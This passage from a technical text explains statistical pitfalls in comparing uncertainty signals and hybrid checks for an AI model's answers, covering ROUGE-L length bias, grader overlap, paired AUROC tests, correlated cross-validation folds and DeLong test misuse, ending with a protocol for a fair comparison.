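If the grading errors are related to one of the scores, the order can change. Answer length is a common cause. Several studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "500 mg" and the assistant answers "The usual adult dose is 500 mg". The answer contains both reference words, but they are only two of its seven words. Its ROUGE-L score is the harmonic mean of these two shares (2/2 and 2/7), which is 0.44, so a grader using the common cut-off of 0.5 marks this correct answer wrong.

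Total probability also tends to be low for this long answer, so the evaluation credits the signal with detecting an error that doesn't exist. A hybrid that includes total probability can get the same undeserved credit. If its combiner is trained on ROUGE-L labels, it may even learn to rate short answers higher, because they are more likely to be labeled correct.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty signals under seven grading methods, using four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the signals changed with the grading method. Answer length alone was competitive with genuine uncertainty signals under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last under language-model graders. The researchers also had four people label each of 450 answers. The language-model graders agreed with the human labels better than the other methods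 did, so the researchers recommend using them after validating them against human labels.

One way to remove the effect of length from ROUGE-L is to count only the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. But a model could then do well by listing several possible doses, one of which is right. A simple test for length bias is to include answer length as a baseline. If length ranks answers well under one grader and badly under another, the first grader is probably biased.

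A language-model grader can introduce another bias if it is also the verifier. Suppose two rules each accept 690 answers, of which 60 are wrong. The first rule uses the grader as its verifier, and the grader marks 30 of the errors as right because it makes the same mistakes in both roles. The second rule uses only confidence, and the grader marks 6 of its errors as right. The measured risks are 4.3% and 7.8%, although both rules have a true risk of 8.7%.

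Santilli and colleagues warn about this overlap but expect its effect to be limited because such graders make fairly few errors. The overlap can easily arise by accident. AlignScore, the small model that FRANQ uses to check whether passages support a claim, was among the graders that agreed most closely with people in Santilli and colleagues' tests, so an evaluation of FRANQ could end up using it as the grader too. Chauhan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade its own short answers, and its self-check was one of the scores they tested. Only the grader had an answer key, which should reduce the overlap but may not eliminate it.

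Shared documents can cause the same problem even when the models differ. If the hospital's medicines reference contains an outdated dose and the evaluator grades against it, the search and the grader will both mark the outdated dose as correct. The evaluator should grade with a different model and different sources, and have people regrade a random sample. The sample should include plenty of answers that passed the check, because shared mistakes will be among them.

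### How much of the difference could be chance

With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.86. This seems to rule out detecting a gain of 0.03. But two scores on the same answers share much of their random error, and most of this shared error cancels when we subtract one AUROC from the other. If both AUROCs have a standard error of SE and their random errors have correlation c, the difference has a standard error of

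SE × √(2(1 − c)).

The standard error of the difference is 0.044 when the correlation c is 0 and 0.014 when c is 0.9. A gain of 0.03 is therefore 0.7 standard errors in the first case and 2.1 in the second, which is just significant at the 5% level. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, part of the manual for a statistics program, attributes the correlation in medical tests to patients who are hard to classify with either test. An analysis that ignores this correlation overstates the standard error and can miss real gains.

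Even a paired test needs many wrong answers to detect a small gain. With c = 0.9, it needs about 390 right and 390 wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.02. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, collecting 390 wrong answers takes about 3,900 questions.

The paired bootstrap is a simple way to compare two AUROCs. We draw as many questions as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, then compute both AUROCs on this draw and record the difference. We repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval. Phalod used this method to compare the self-check with the averaged likelihood. It also works for AURC, total loss or the risk at a fixed coverage. If the test set contains several answers to one question, we should draw questions and keep their answers together.

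When two rules have the same coverage, only the answers that one accepts and the other refuses affect the comparison. Suppose that in the counting example, the hybrid and confidence alone both accept the same 31 wrong answers. The hybrid also accepts 6 wrong answers that confidence alone refuses, and confidence alone accepts 20 that the hybrid refuses. If the rules were equally good, each of these 26 errors would be equally likely to come from either rule, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 20 would occur about 1% of the time. Comparing the totals of 37 and 51 errors as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a difference of only 1.5 standard errors.

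A study that tests several hybrids also has to correct for the number of tests. The Holm correction sorts k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. With 17 hybrids, the smallest p-value must be below 0.003 to count as significant.

### Repeated splits are not new data

Many researchers repeat a comparison on different splits of the same data, for example by cross-validation, and then run a test across the results. The splits share most of their training answers, so their results are correlated. If the results of K folds have a true variance of σ² and a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of their average is

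σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K,

but an ordinary t-test estimates it as about σ²(1 − ρ)/K. With ten folds and a correlation of only 0.1, the true standard error is 1.45 times the estimated one.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often statistical tests find a false difference between models that are equally good by construction. The tests should do so 5% of the time. With one round of tenfold cross-validation, the two most common tests did so 19% of the time, and with 30 rounds, 77% of the time. Of 210 studies in prominent journals that tested results from cross-validation, 97% ignored the correlation between folds.

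The error grows with repetition because a finite dataset nearly always favours one model slightly. Repeating the splits measures this accidental advantage more precisely, so it becomes more likely to pass the test as if it were a general one. Chauhan and colleagues averaged over 25 random splits, which reduces the noise from any one split but doesn't add new questions. A standard error computed from the spread of the 25 results would be much too small.

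Traub and colleagues seem to have a related problem. They treated 500 bootstrap samples as separate observations in their significance tests, and concluded that their rankings were stable. With enough bootstrap samples, almost any difference would pass such a test. This weakens the evidence that the differences between individual methods would hold on new data, but it doesn't affect their formula or their finding that AURC and AUGRC rank methods differently.

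The simplest solution is to test on data that were not used in any part of training or selection. When data are too scarce for this, Zeng and colleagues suggest SHARP, a method that repeatedly splits the data into halves. Each split gives a pair of independent results, and these pairs can be used to estimate the correlation that ordinary cross-validation leaves unknown.

### Why the DeLong test misleads for nested models

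The DeLong test is a standard way to compare two AUROCs on the same answers. For each score, it computes the share of wrong answers that rank below each right answer and the share of right answers that rank above each wrong answer. It then calculates the standard error of the difference from how much these shares vary and how strongly they correlate between the two scores.

A logistic regression hybrid and the same regression without the check are *nested models*, because setting the check's weight to zero turns the first into the second. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, warn against using the DeLong test for such pairs when the same data are used to fit and compare them. If the check adds nothing, its fitted weight is close to zero and the two models rank the answers almost identically. The difference between their AUROCs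 then doesn't follow the normal distribution the test assumes. According to *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models* (2012), both the difference and its estimated variance are seriously biased in this situation. In practice, the test rarely finds a significant difference, even when the added score is useful.

Chen and colleagues point out that the problem is how researchers use the test, which is meant for comparing two fixed models on data not used to fit them. When they simulated that situation with equally good models and as few as 50 cases in each class, the false positive rate was close to the intended 5%.

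To find out whether a check adds information beyond confidence, we fit a logistic regression on confidence (u) and the check score (v), and test whether θ₂, the weight on v, is zero. The Wald test divides the estimate of θ₂ by its standard error and rejects zero at the 5% level if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The likelihood-ratio test fits the model with and without v and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. A value above 3.84 is significant at the same level. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* recommends choosing one such test in advance. Requiring a significant rise in AUROC as well only makes a useful signal harder to detect.

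These tests can make v appear informative just because it partly corrects for a curved relationship between confidence and the log odds, so the model should include a curved term for u as well. They also produce too many false positives when there are many scores and few labels. Chen and colleagues simulated adding a useless sixteenth score to fifteen others. With 90 cases in total, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive 10% of the time and the Wald test 8%, instead of 5%. With 960 cases, both rates were below 6%. An older test based on the F distribution had the right rate at every sample size, but it assumes that the scores follow bell curves.

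A significant θ₂ shows that v contains information, but the fitted hybrid may still use it poorly. To find out whether the hybrid outperforms confidence on new questions, we freeze both rules and compare them on separate test answers, using the DeLong test or the paired bootstrap. The test of θ₂ and this comparison can disagree when there is too little data to estimate good weights. In that case, the hospital should collect more labels before adopting the hybrid or giving up on the check.

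### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Before looking at any test results, write down the coverage or error rate that matters, the losses, the price of a check and the measure that will decide the comparison.
2. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets, keeping rewordings of the same question together. Make the test set large enough to contain several hundred wrong answers if the expected gain is small.
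3. Fix one answer per question. Grade the answers with a model and sources that none of the rules use, and have people regrade a sample.
4. Compute every score for every answer, record its cost, and keep the questions for which a check returns nothing.
5. Tune confidence alone, the check alone, an equally weighted average and the fitted hybrid on the same labels, with comparable budgets.
6. Use the validation set to choose one hybrid, its path of thresholds and the best single signal, then freeze them.
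7. Run the frozen rules once on the test set. For each, report the number of answers given, the errors among them, the number of checks and the total loss, and count every answer that reaches the user.
8. Report the difference between the hybrid and the best single signal at the same coverage, with a 95% confidence interval from a paired method.
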